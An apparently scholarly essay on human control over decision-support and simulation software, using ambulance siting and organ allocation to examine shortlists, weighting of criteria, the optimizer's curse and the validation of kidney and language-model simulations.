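A new search offers more, because she can learn from it as well as use it to change things. If she closes the bridge in the data and the predicted village waits stay the same, she learns that the simulator ignores the road network. But a new search takes time, and she may need an analyst willing to run it.

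More power also makes her responsible for more. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she isn't responsible in autumn for a delay that all three plans share if she has to pick one of them, but she is if she can reject all three.

Sterz and colleagues, writing about people who supervise a system, warn of role conflicts when the supervisor also uses it to make decisions. Their example is a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness while inviting only the most promising candidates. The official has a similar conflict, because she has to check the results of criteria she chose. Paperwork could make the conflict worse, since she may pick a plan she doubts if she must file a report to reject the list but not to pick from it.

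They do count some kinds of preselection as helpful. A hiring tool might set aside the evaluations that were obviously fair so that the supervisor can concentrate on the rest. This improves her knowledge because the cases she doesn't see don't need her attention. With a shortlist of plans, however, the software may have discarded one that the person choosing would have preferred.

### Can control come before the decision?

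Wood thinks many versions of the demand for meaningful human control are too strong. He describes versions that require a person to control every individual attack as bans in disguise, because they rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades and that have to react without waiting for a person.

Wood also rejects tracking as a requirement. An owner who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature, even though the thermostat can't respond when a visiting colleague has a condition that makes cold dangerous. If the colleague falls ill, the owner was forgetful but still had control. A defender of tracking could answer that the owner is part of the system and can turn up the heat. Wood thinks the owner would have control even if he could change the setting only early in the morning.

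The two sides seem to mean different things by control. For Wood, it depends on whether a machine carries out what a person set it to do, while on the tracking view it depends on whether the result would change if an important new reason came up. The official has controlled the ambulance plans in Wood's sense since she set the criteria. That may be a fair use of the word, but this kind of control doesn't help the villages.

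Wood proposes that people can exercise control in advance by setting limits. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who understands this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when few civilians are driving heavy machinery. Wood puts such a commander in the "policy loop", where people set the rules, even though nobody is in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. This contradicts Roff and Moyes, who want a person to judge each attack.

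Wood is more worried about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons. He calls the weapon in his example "will-extending" because it carries out an intention the commander already had. Decision support is often "will-offloading" because the recommendation arrives before the person has formed a view, and the person then defers to it. A person who only approves recommendations may therefore have less control than a commander who launches a weapon that nobody can recall.

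One objection is that somebody sets the parameters of a decision-support system too. Wood replies that the user of a weapon has to think through the whole engagement before launching the weapon, whereas the user of decision support comes in after the software has produced its answer. This reply is weaker when an official set the criteria herself, because she did some of the thinking in advance.

But the official probably didn't do enough. Wood says people must be able to reasonably foresee what a system will bring about. The commander knows roughly what an anti-tank weapon might hit, but a search through 30 million plans is useful largely because it finds plans that nobody foresaw. The official therefore can't claim that setting her criteria amounted to approving those plans, and she still has to examine them herself.

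### When reasons don't settle the choice

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons favour one option. Kozlovski objects that often they make no option best, yet don't make the options equally good either. He calls this reasons underdetermination. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. There are good reasons for each, and neither career need be better. But they aren't equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

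The ambulance plans can present the same difficulty. North is faster on average, but South prevents the longest waits in the villages. Even someone who understands all this and has unlimited computing power may find no fact that makes one plan the right choice.

Designers can force an answer by giving each reason a weight. Kozlovski thinks this may mean inventing a unit of measurement. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with a mutiny, who has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Software could score every factor and add up the points, but he finds this absurd.

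Underdetermination also makes tracing harder. Suppose software recommends giving an organ to patient A, and patient B's doctor asks why. Citing A's age isn't enough, because other factors favour B. Kozlovski argues that if designers build in a method for resolving such cases, the doctor needs to know what trade-offs it contains. The lung score does fairly well here because its weights are public and explain how it ranked the patients. The committee still has to answer for whether those weights were right.

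Kozlovski mentions several possible solutions but leaves it to later research to test them. People could define a vague criterion exactly, for example by deciding that "fast" refers to the average wait rather than the longest. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Others would have software make no recommendation in such cases, though Kozlovski points out that this could make the software nearly useless if the cases are common.

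If the software removed only the dominated plans and a person committed to one of the rest, that choice would, on Chang's view, be very much the person's own. But the developer also sets a rule that cuts the efficient plans to three. The reasons don't settle which efficient plan to choose, so by setting that rule the developer makes part of the choice before anyone else has a chance to commit to a plan.

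### Enough time to judge

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply the demand for meaningful human control to military decision-support systems. They give people three roles: catching the system's failures, being accountable, and acting as the moral agents behind a decision. They argue that time pressure, too much information and pressure from superiors can prevent even someone with the final say from catching failures, leaving only a façade of control.

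Under their "extended" requirement, decision-makers must be in a position to do four things:

- assess whether what the system claims to have detected is true
- form well-informed judgements about its recommendations
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on them
- filter the information and advice it provides

Sometimes the lack of time is unavoidable. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Software that detects launches faster might give leaders longer to think. But a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody would have to check each warning, and that could use up all the time the software saved.

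In other cases superiors create the pressure. Amoroso and colleagues cite anonymously sourced reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call on Israeli targeting in Gaza. According to these reports, one system raised the number of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and staff felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person another system marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Amoroso and colleagues treat this use as alleged. If the reports are accurate, a person was in the loop for every strike but could not have done most of the four things on the list.

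The proposed remedies are interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility, and training that makes people more sceptical of the software. A commander who fears a faster enemy would find it hard to slow down, which is why the proposal also includes a treaty or, failing that, rules in national military manuals.

The requirement covers the information and advice that reach the decision-maker. That suits a list of targets, where the main danger is a wrong name. But with a shortlist, it doesn't cover the plans that the software discarded, so the official could satisfy every point by checking only the three she was shown.

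### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In a car, by contrast, the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person blamed is usually the operator closest to the accident, who may have had little control over it.

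An organisation can appear to satisfy any theory that requires a responsible human just by naming one. Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The safety driver, the engineers, the designers, the company and the legislators who allowed the car onto public roads were all candidates for blame. He says that arbitrarily designating the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy tracing, since the responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act. Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, people are also not responsible for things they couldn't influence or didn't know enough about.

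These replies defend the theories well, but an organisation can still blame the wrong person. A shortlist makes that easier because it leaves a record of what looks like a free choice. If villagers die waiting for an ambulance, the log will show that the official had three plans and signed one. Any alternative she never saw will be missing from the record unless someone also kept the discarded plans.

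People who choose from a shortlist may not always take the blame. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that operators who override the software will be personally blamed if things go wrong, but can blame the AI if they accept a bad recommendation. People may also feel less responsible when they have little choice. Participants in *Don't blame me* (2026) who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash, though a court or a bereaved family might still hold them responsible.

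### Control for what?

Having someone to hold responsible is only one reason to want human control. People may also want it for safety, for moral reasons such as dignity, for democratic consent, or to keep the public's trust in an institution. A shortlist can serve one of these purposes while defeating another.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, people should be involved at the stage where they prevent the most errors, and only testing can show which stage that is. A shortlist may help by removing clearly worse plans that a tired person might choose. But if the software's top plan regularly turned out better than the plans people chose, safety would be a reason to take the choice away from them.

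People concerned about dignity may think it's wrong for a machine to have the last word on killing someone or ending their medical care, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a person. A commander who picks one of three possible strikes meets that requirement for a human decision, whether or not he picks well. But to be responsible for the choice, he also has to know enough to answer for it.

Democratic consent requires the people affected to understand a decision well enough to accept or challenge it. A shortlist that only officials see does little to help them do that. Villagers can object to the plan the county adopts, but they can't argue for an alternative they have never heard of. People can also know who is responsible for a decision without having consented to it. The network's board clearly made the decision to raise the distance weight in the lung score, but patients could comment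 only after the vote.

An institution that mainly wants public trust may need only the appearance of human control. A shortlist easily provides that appearance, because a committee choosing between three plans looks much the same whether the plans are very different or nearly identical. The appearance of control can also make the system less safe if analysts check the simulator less carefully because they assume the committee will catch any mistakes.

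## How much is decided when the criteria are set?

The people who set the criteria might control a great deal, even if the person who later picks from three similar plans controls very little. They state what matters before the search begins, and the machine only looks for plans that fit. If that is right, a shortlist does little harm, because people have already made the important decision.

### The case for deciding in advance

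Suppose the county board votes in an open meeting that response time counts for 60% of a plan's score and cost for 40%. Nobody knows yet which villages will gain, so members can't easily tilt the weights towards their own districts. Residents can read the weights and object to them. The same weights then apply to every plan, and a tired official can't forget one. Legislatures do much the same when they pass general rules and leave others to apply them.

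The US organ network's ethics committee made a similar case for replacing the old allocation rules with a score. In OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* (2021), it judged the change by three principles. Utility means the greatest net benefit to the community, and equity means a fair distribution of that benefit. Transparency, which the committee ties to patients' autonomy, means rules that patients can understand well enough to have a say. The committee thought a score could serve all three because it combines many facts about a patient and shows how much each one counts.

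Both arguments give good reasons to think that the final pick isn't all that matters, but they depend on the people setting the criteria knowing what they are asking for.

### Weights before the plans, or after?

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes two basic ways for software to handle several goals. In the first, people or a learning process set a weight for each goal, and the computer adds up each option's weighted scores and returns the option with the highest total. In the second, the computer finds the Pareto-efficient options, and people look at those before saying how much of one goal they would give up for another.

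Setting the criteria before seeing the options can change the result. A board that decides in advance to pay up to €600,000 a year for each minute saved gets North, which costs €1 million more than Central and saves two more minutes. Its members may never hear about Central. If they had seen both plans, some might have decided that two minutes weren't worth €1 million. When they set the price, they may have been imagining a minute off a 20-minute wait, but the actual wait was 10 minutes.

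Wang's example of the second method is a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how to distribute donated livers. They simulated hundreds of versions of seven distribution schemes and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance livers travelled. They then plotted the efficient policies and left the choice to the policy community, which could see how many more deaths fairer access between regions would cause.

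Seeing the plans first can also make a board less impartial. Once members know that North puts an ambulance beside their own district, they may give speed more weight because their district would benefit. Fixing the weights in advance protects against this, but the board must then choose them without the information the plans provide.

### A plan that no weights can select

A board that knows exactly what it wants may still be unable to express it in weights. Suppose three plans cut waiting times in a town and in the surrounding villages, which together have as many residents as the town.

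| Plan | Minutes saved in the town | Minutes saved in the villages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is Pareto-efficient, because A is worse for the villages and B is worse for the town. It is also the most even-handed of the three. Let *w* be the weight on the town, anywhere from 0 to 1, so that the villages get 1 − *w*. The scores are

A = 10*w*

B = 10(1 − *w*)

C = 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

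A scores at least 5 when *w* is at least one half, and B scores more than 5 when *w* is below that. C always scores 4, so it loses under every possible weight. Members who wanted to treat both groups alike would never see C, whatever value of *w* they tried.

C loses because it falls short of (5, 5), the point halfway between A and B. If it saved each group six minutes, it would win at any weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

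Now suppose the board requires every plan to save each group at least three minutes. Only C qualifies. Ranking the plans by the smallest saving any group gets also puts C first, since C scores 4 and the others score 0. If each saving counts as its square root, so that the first few minutes matter more than later ones, C ranks first for any *w* between about 0.37 and 0.63.

These changes don't alter the facts about the plans. Adding up minutes treats a minute as equally valuable whoever gets it, while a minimum share entitles each group to some of the minutes. Whoever picks the formula is deciding which is fairer, and that person may be a programmer who thinks of the choice as a technical detail.

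C isn't obviously the right plan, because it saves eight minutes in total and the others save ten. If the county could run A and B in alternate years, each group would save five minutes on average, and C would no longer be efficient. Always favouring the group that gains least can also go too far, since that rule prefers C to a plan that saves 3.9 minutes in the town and 40 in the villages. A board could debate all of this, but it won't if the software already has a weighted sum built in.

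### Values with no number

People can give weight only to things that someone has measured. OPTN's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project* (2020) lists 11 entries that the lung committee had considered and expected to leave out of the score. The committee had evidence for some of these decisions. For example, it left out the time a lung spends without a blood supply, partly because an analysis found no relationship between the distance a lung travelled and the recipient's survival.

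Other entries were dropped because the data or the analysis didn't exist. The network didn't collect enough information to predict which offers surgeons would accept. Matching donor and recipient by size looked like a promising way to predict results, but it needed more work than the committee could do at the time. If an organ has no scoring system for survival after a transplant, that goal has an effective weight of 0% until somebody builds one. Nobody has to defend that weight when it results from missing data, although few people would be willing to.

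OPTN's ethics committee raised the same problem for quality of life, ability to function and employment, which may matter to patients as much as how long they live. It also warned that historical data include too few people from groups the health system has served poorly, so forecasts are less accurate for them.

One remedy is to measure a proxy. The lung committee used distance partly as a proxy for burdens it couldn't measure directly, such as the hours surgeons spend away from their hospitals. The philosopher Ruth Chang considers heavy reliance on proxies a basic mistake in AI design. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports the example of a hiring program that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and so may mark down good applicants from different backgrounds. Distance was probably better than no measure at all for lungs, but the people who set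 its weight need to remember that it also represents these other burdens.

A value can also be included in the rules but have almost no effect. The lung committee kept waiting time only as a tiebreaker. The old score ran to 16 decimal places, so there were hardly any ties, and the committee expected few under the new one. It limited the role of waiting time because rewarding time on the list favours patients who are well enough to wait. But a patient who reads that waiting time is part of the policy could easily think it matters more than it does.

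### Limits that remove options

A hard limit has the opposite effect, because nothing can outweigh it. If the county caps yearly spending at €3.9 million, the cap excludes North for being €100,000 over, and the shortlist doesn't show the official that North was ever an option. The old lung rules contained limits like this. When the donor was under 18, an 11-year-old would generally receive the offer before a 15-year-old at a similar distance, however sick the older child was.

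Some limits should be this strict. OPTN's ethics committee says the network should reject a policy of giving organs to the most economically productive patients even if the public supported it. But the software enforces a limit copied from last year's budget as strictly as one that protects people from discrimination. Analysts can find the limits worth discussing by loosening each one slightly and rerunning the search. If another €100,000 would allow a plan that is two minutes faster, they should tell the board.

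The ethics committee wanted "guardrails" to protect disadvantaged patients, but warned that setting thresholds for many overlapping groups could cancel the efficiency gains and make the score very hard to understand.

### Where do the weights come from?

One method, revealed preference, infers people's priorities from their past decisions. UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation* describes how staff applied it to lungs. They took thousands of match runs, the computer-generated lists that rank patients for each donor, and used a statistical model to compare the first patient with everyone lower down, then the second patient with everyone below them, and so on. This produced a simple weighted score that was 80 to 90% correlated with the real rankings.

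Distance turned out to have 81% of the weight, urgency 7% and survival after the transplant only 3%. James Alcorn of UNOS recalled that "many folks were shocked".

The exercise was useful because it measured something people had only suspected, but its figures would have been poor weights for a new policy. A computer had produced the lists by following the rulebook, so they didn't show what any doctor or patient wanted. The rulebook also sorted patients by zone before considering urgency, and a weighted sum can imitate that only by giving distance a very large weight. Distance came out as more than 11 times as important as urgency, which probably nobody ever believed.

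The laws, habits and prejudices of the time shaped even the past choices that people made themselves. OPTN's ethics committee calls this problem path dependency and warns that a score designed to reproduce old results will carry over any bias in them. The network used the inferred weights as a baseline, and as a possible fallback if the community couldn't agree on anything more ambitious. Limits can also carry over the past, since a rule that no gap between groups may grow wider than before uses the old gaps as its starting point.

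The network used a form of pairwise comparison called the Analytic Hierarchy Process for new weights. A participant sees two attributes, such as urgency and travel efficiency, and states which is more important and by how much. Someone who rates urgency as twice as important as survival, and survival as three times as important as distance, ends up with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. Real answers are rarely so consistent. The same person may then rate urgency as four times as important as distance, although the first two answers imply six, and the software has to find weights that come close to all three. UNOS chose the method partly because patients' and donors' families could use it.

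The table sets the results, in percent, beside the weights in the final policy. Smaller factors make up the rest.

| Factor | Inferred from old policy | Community, 2020 | Lung committee, October 2020 | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for children | Part of the remaining 9 | 22.3 | 31.6 | 20 |
| Urgency | 7 | 17.9 | 28.5 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 25 |
| Patient biology | Part of the remaining 9 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 15 |
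| Placement efficiency | 81 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 10 |

The weight the committee gave to survival almost doubled between October 2020 and the final policy. Its members had seen simulated results in the meantime, though that may not be the only reason for the change. Their first answers were unlikely to be final, because a question about whether urgency matters more than distance doesn't specify how much urgency or how much distance. Most people would fly a lung a long way to save someone close to death, but few would do so for a patient only slightly sicker than one nearby.

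### When there is no right weight to find

Better questions may not be enough, because sometimes neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good either, as with the careers of lawyer and clarinettist. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls such options "on a par" and a choice between them a hard choice.

A small improvement to one option doesn't settle a hard choice. If the board's members are torn between North and South, they may be just as torn after somebody finds a way to run South for €10,000 less.

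The members may struggle to choose even when they have all the relevant information. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, uses Chang's example of a person who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet. She knows exactly how each one tastes, but she may find neither tastier and still be undecided when someone adds whipped cream to the pie. Wang agrees that such choices are hard in themselves, but notes that a minority of philosophers attribute all the difficulty to ignorance.

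A program that gives each plan a single score can't represent this relation, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. North comes out ahead, behind or tied, and the official never learns that the reasons didn't settle the choice. Chang also thinks that nothing about the options in a hard choice could justify tossing a coin between them, but Wang would allow it for a minor choice, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

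In the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares a machine that always ranks options to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and present them to people, who can then commit to one option.

A decision analyst could reply that the county has to adopt some plan. If it picks North over Central, it pays €1 million for two minutes whether or not anyone writes the price down, and a written price is easier to criticise. Analysts can also identify the efficient plans without ranking them, as the liver researchers did, or try a range of weights and show which plans rank first under at least some of them.

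The analyst could add that parity can lead to inconsistent choices. A county torn between North and both versions of South might switch from the cheaper South to North one year, and from North to the more expensive South the next. It would then be paying €10,000 more for the same service. Chang's idea of commitment offers some protection, because a county that has committed to North has a reason to stay with it.

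The reply shows that software can leave room for hard choices, but people can't tell from a list of efficient plans which choices are hard. Wang points out that an easy choice can look the same as a hard one. A plan that costs €10 million more and saves one second is efficient if no other plan is as fast, but the board would reject it at once. Wang also criticises Chang and Goodman for not saying which kind of AI they mean. A language model, for instance, can readily describe a choice as hard.

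Setting weights may be a way to commit. The lung committee had to weigh urgency against survival after the transplant. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*, in Tech Policy Press, suggests there may be no objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. The committee gave the two equal points and published them. If several sets of weights were on a par, the committee's choice looks like the kind of commitment Chang asks for. Goodman allows for something similar when he says people must commit to one conception of fairness, which an AI system can then apply.

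Chang's criticism applies better to weights that nobody committed to. Wang describes driverless cars whose software adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives acceptably, and nobody claims the resulting weights are an ethical judgement about who should bear which risks.

### Who gets to commit?

A county board commits on behalf of the villages, whereas someone who commits to being a philosopher mostly lives with the consequences herself. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to groups and treats their hard choices as political, because people differ in their interests and power.

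Experts are the usual candidates to set the criteria. OPTN's ethics committee repeats the bioethicist Robert Veatch's warning about the "generalization of expertise", the assumption that someone with scientific knowledge is also an expert on the value judgements in a policy. A surgeon knows how long a lung can last outside the body, but that doesn't settle how many deaths to accept in exchange for a shorter flight. The committee accepts that clinicians, unlike most of the public, have seen patients wait and die, but adds that years of such experience can make people less sensitive.

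According to the ethics committee, the "community" in the table consisted largely of scientific, clinical and professional experts, along with some highly engaged patients and donor families. The committee wanted a wider group that included members of the public, since any of them might one day need an organ or donate one. Villagers would have a similar claim to help set the ambulance criteria, and perhaps a stronger one if the simulation imitates their behaviour.

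Officials can consult the people affected and still make the decision themselves. OPTN held that patients are as capable of value judgements as anyone else, but the majority's view did not bind the lung committee, because its proposal also had to comply with federal law. Officials also have the legal authority to overrule experts, as the network's board did when it raised the weight on distance. Participation can also favour people who are already well placed. The ethics committee feared that patients with more resources would get the best advocates and that others would find the score bewildering.

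People rarely count vendors among the decision-makers. Decision Lens, an analytics company, helped run the network's pairwise exercise, but there is no sign that it steered the answers, and the lung committee had chosen the attributes itself. But a county that buys a finished product may get the vendor's standard criteria and a weighted sum without realising that it could have chosen different criteria or another way of combining them.

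The ethics committee suggests that people who can't agree on principles agree instead on a procedure called accountability for reasonableness. The procedure requires decision-makers to publish the grounds for their decision, rely on reasons that those affected can accept as relevant, and revise the decision when new evidence or arguments appear. Someone also has to enforce these conditions. The committee admits that the procedure doesn't settle who should set the weights or how often to revisit them.

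To publish the grounds, the county would have to disclose more than the weights. Villagers can't ask why plan C never appeared unless they also know that the software adds up the minutes.

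## Can the options a simulation ranks highest be trusted?

Even if the county board publishes its criteria and the formula that combines them, and everyone accepts both, the software still ranks plans by their predicted results, and every prediction is partly wrong. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the simulator overestimated how well it would do. The more plans the software compares, the more likely it is that an overestimate helped the top plan.

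### The luckiest of a thousand plans

Suppose the board ranks plans by yearly deaths among emergency patients and, without the board knowing it, every plan would lead to 300. The simulator's estimate for each plan is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 deaths, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 280 and 320. The errors are independent and average out to zero. But the software puts the plan with the lowest estimate first, and the lowest of many estimates nearly always contains a large error in that plan's favour.

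| Plans compared | How much better than average the top plan looks |
|---|---|
| 3 | 17 deaths |
| 10 | 31 deaths |
| 100 | 50 deaths |
| 1,000 | 65 deaths |
| 30 million | 110 deaths |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who takes such estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to fall short of its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

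Comparing the shortlisted plans won't expose the problem. If the list shows the top three of 1,000, the second and third plans will appear to prevent about 59 and 56 more deaths than the average plan, so all three will seem to be evidence that big improvements are possible. The present arrangement, which nobody selected for its score, will look far worse than any of them. The county might then close a station because it expects to save 65 lives a year, even though the change wouldn't save any.

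The effect shrinks when the plans' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, three options have true values a fixed distance apart. Scaled to this example, with a gap of 20 deaths, the software picks the best plan 73% of the time and overstates the winner by about 11 deaths. With a gap of 60, it picks the best plan 98% of the time and overstates the winner by just over one death. The original article gave much smaller overstatements, about four deaths instead of 11 for the 20-death gap, because of a mistake in its simulation.

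The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the mistake is believing the top option's score, not necessarily choosing that option. He compares this to the winner's curse in bidding, where the lowest bidder for a job has probably underestimated the cost. If every estimate is equally noisy, the top plan is still the best bet, but the board should expect less from it than its score suggests.

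### Pulling the estimates back

The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average of all the plans:

*corrected estimate* = *average* + *k* × (*estimate* − *average*), where *k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and τ is that of the true differences between plans. Suppose σ is 20 deaths and τ is 10. Then *k* is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. If the average estimate is 300 deaths, a plan with an estimate of 235 gets a corrected estimate of 300 − 0.2 × 65 = 287. The board should expect that plan to save 13 lives compared with the average, rather than the 65 implied by the original estimate. If the plans were all equally good, τ and *k* would be zero and every corrected estimate would be 300.

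This correction can also change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the program ran a second plan 16 times and the average was 265 deaths. Averaging over 16 runs cuts the error to 5 deaths, so *k* is 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 300 − 0.8 × 35 = 272. That is 15 deaths lower than the first plan's corrected estimate, although the second plan's raw score was 30 deaths higher.

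Analysts can measure σ by running one plan repeatedly with different random numbers. They can work out τ from the spread of all the estimates, which reflects both true differences and errors. But if they pool an unusual plan with hundreds of ordinary ones, the formula will pull it towards their average even if it is much better. A more direct check is to run the finalists again with fresh random numbers, because the luck that put them on the list won't carry over. At a minute per run, 100 new runs for each of three plans would take five hours.

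None of this helps with errors that the plans share. If the simulator leaves out winter ice and so predicts 30 too few deaths for every plan, the ranking stays the same but every prediction is wrong. The new runs repeat the mistake, and if they agree closely with one another, the simulator can look more accurate than it is.

Some shared flaws favour one kind of plan. The simulator that treats the bridge as open overrates every plan that serves the far villages from the town, and a search through thousands of plans can fill the whole shortlist with them. More computing time reduces random errors, but it also gives the search more chances to find plans that benefit from the flaw. Somebody has to compare the simulation with the real world to find this kind of error.

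### Eleven years of German kidneys

Developers often test a simulator by checking whether it reproduces the past. Kakavand, Coemans and colleagues (2026), in *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany*, did this for 2006 to 2017. Their program starts with the real waiting list of 1 January 2006 and moves forward in steps of about ten days. At each step it adds new patients and donated kidneys, applies simplified allocation rules, estimates whether patients and doctors accept each offer, and removes people who die or become too ill for surgery. They ran it five times and compared the median results with the national registry.

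| Result by 1 January 2017 | Registry | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants from deceased donors since 2006 | 19,517 | 19,517 |
| People on the waiting list | 11,722 | 11,828 |
| People on the list who could have surgery at once | 7,502 | 7,948 |
| People who left the list through death or poor health since 2006 | 7,728 | 7,461 |
| Median time from first dialysis to transplant | 5.81 years | 6.95 years |

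Most of these figures are close, but the perfect match in the first row shows very little, because the modellers supplied the program with the number of kidneys transplanted each year. They also supplied the number of new patients and used the same registry to estimate how quickly people leave the list. The program was therefore tested against data used to build it. The wait for a transplant, which nobody supplied directly, came out almost 14 months too long. A harder test would be to fit the model to the first six years and predict the last five.

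Such a check can still catch serious mistakes. If the simulated waiting list had doubled while the real one stayed level, nobody should have used the program to compare policies. But passing the check shows only that the program works under the old rules. The US lung simulator also gave the correct share of type O recipients under the old policy but badly overestimated it under the new one. The flaw probably hadn't mattered before because the old policy preferred exact blood type matches.

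Kakavand and colleagues also used their model to test ending the European Senior Program, which currently gives kidneys from donors aged 65 or over mainly to patients in the same age group. In the simulation, the share of transplants going to patients aged 65 or over fell from 28.7% to 16.1%, and their median wait after starting dialysis rose from 4.33 to 6.97 years. Adults under 65 waited about eight months less, and predicted results after surgery improved slightly.

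Those predictions depend on who would accept an older kidney if the program ended. The modellers took the acceptance rates from the general allocation scheme, where older kidneys may arrive through a rescue procedure for organs that are hard to place. Patients and surgeons might respond differently if such offers became routine, and we can't tell how from records from 2006 to 2017. Under the current rules, the number of people leaving the list varied by only 150 between the model's five runs, but every run used the same assumption about acceptance, so that small variation doesn't show whether the assumption is right.

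Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) simulated kidney allocation in Australia in *simKAP*. In almost all comparisons, the simulation matched real data best when it included both a changing waiting list and doctors' and patients' decisions about whether to accept a kidney. They warn that many allocation models have not been shown to work well when conditions differ from their original assumptions. New policies are often meant to change those conditions.

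The German experiment also shows how a simulation can make a bad result look good. Without the senior program, the waiting list ended 648 people shorter, mainly because 611 more people had died or become permanently unfit for surgery. Software told to minimize the waiting list would count this as an improvement. Kakavand and colleagues noticed and explained the deaths, but a person shown only a ranking by list length would have no reason to ask about them.

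### When the simulated people are language models

A kidney simulator needs to predict little more than whether people accept an offer. Simulations with language models are meant to predict much more, such as how residents react to a new rule and what they tell their neighbours. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that officials shouldn't base important decisions on such simulations until certain safeguards are in place.

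Part of their argument concerns accuracy. Simulated people may behave like stereotypes, and nobody can observe what real people would have done under a policy that never took effect, so analysts can't use the usual machine learning test of comparing predictions with known answers. The German kidney model and an experienced official's guess can't be tested this way either, so the problem doesn't show that language models are worse than the alternatives. But analysts can read and debate the kidney model's rule for accepting an offer, while a language model's reasons for having a simulated villager drive to hospital are much harder to inspect.

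A simulation can also be dangerous because it is accurate. Luo and colleagues describe a simulation of the crowd at a large event, which could help planners improve an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most harm. Their other example is a model of how immigrants behave, which could help a government design better services or plan more effective deportations. They propose three preconditions, which the table applies to the county.

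| Precondition | What it would require of the county |
|---|---|
| Do not treat simulations of marginalized populations as neutral technical outputs | Check the simulated behaviour of disabled or poor residents against what those residents report, and put on record which groups the model can't represent |
| Do not simulate populations without their participation | Let villagers help choose the scenarios and the results to measure before anyone builds the model, and later help to check and interpret it |
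| Do not simulate without accountability | Record who made each choice, have someone independent validate the model, and give villagers a formal way to contest its use |

The first precondition is needed because historical records may themselves reflect unfair treatment. Suppose ambulances have always reached one village late, so its residents drive to hospital instead. The county's records will then show few calls from the village. A model that matches those records perfectly will predict low demand, and the software will give the village even less cover. More data of the same kind would make the prediction look more certain, but asking the villagers would probably quickly reveal the mistake.

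Luo and colleagues go further and say that any divergence between the model and a community's own reports is a failure of the model. That seems too strong, since people can misremember what they did or be wrong about what they would do. A disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but sometimes the investigation will show that the model was right. Meeting the preconditions also takes time and money, so a county that has to decide within a week may have to use a simpler simulation or none.

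### Two billion policies and a model that rates stories

In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a more limited role than acting out a population. It rewrote short stories about a harm as if certain policies were in force, then rated how bad the harm still was.

The study covers three harms from AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the policies, such as requiring publishers to be transparent about their use of AI. For political manipulation there were 31, which gives just over two billion possible combinations. An evolutionary algorithm searched these, giving each combination the score

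*score* = α × *harm reduction* − β × *cost* + γ × *public support*

where α, β and γ are the weights. The language model supplied the harm reduction, by rating the severity and reach of the harm from 1 to 5 before and after each rewrite. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and public support came from an earlier survey. They ran the search with several sets of weights. These are averages across the three harms:

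| What the score counted | Policies chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| Harm reduction at half, the others at a quarter each | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

The weights clearly change the result, but the last column is odd because a single policy achieves almost three-quarters of the reduction that 11 policies do. One well-chosen policy may really produce most of the reduction, or a language model told to rewrite a story with a policy in force may tend to write that the policy helped. The study can't separate these explanations because it measures perceived harm in stories, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge.

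For 18 stories rated by 109 people, the model's ratings had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for reach. Those are respectable figures for a subjective task, especially since individual raters in an earlier data set had barely agreed with one another. But the search then scored far more stories and kept the combinations with the highest scores. A model that rates typical stories accurately can still be wrong about stories selected because it rated them highly.

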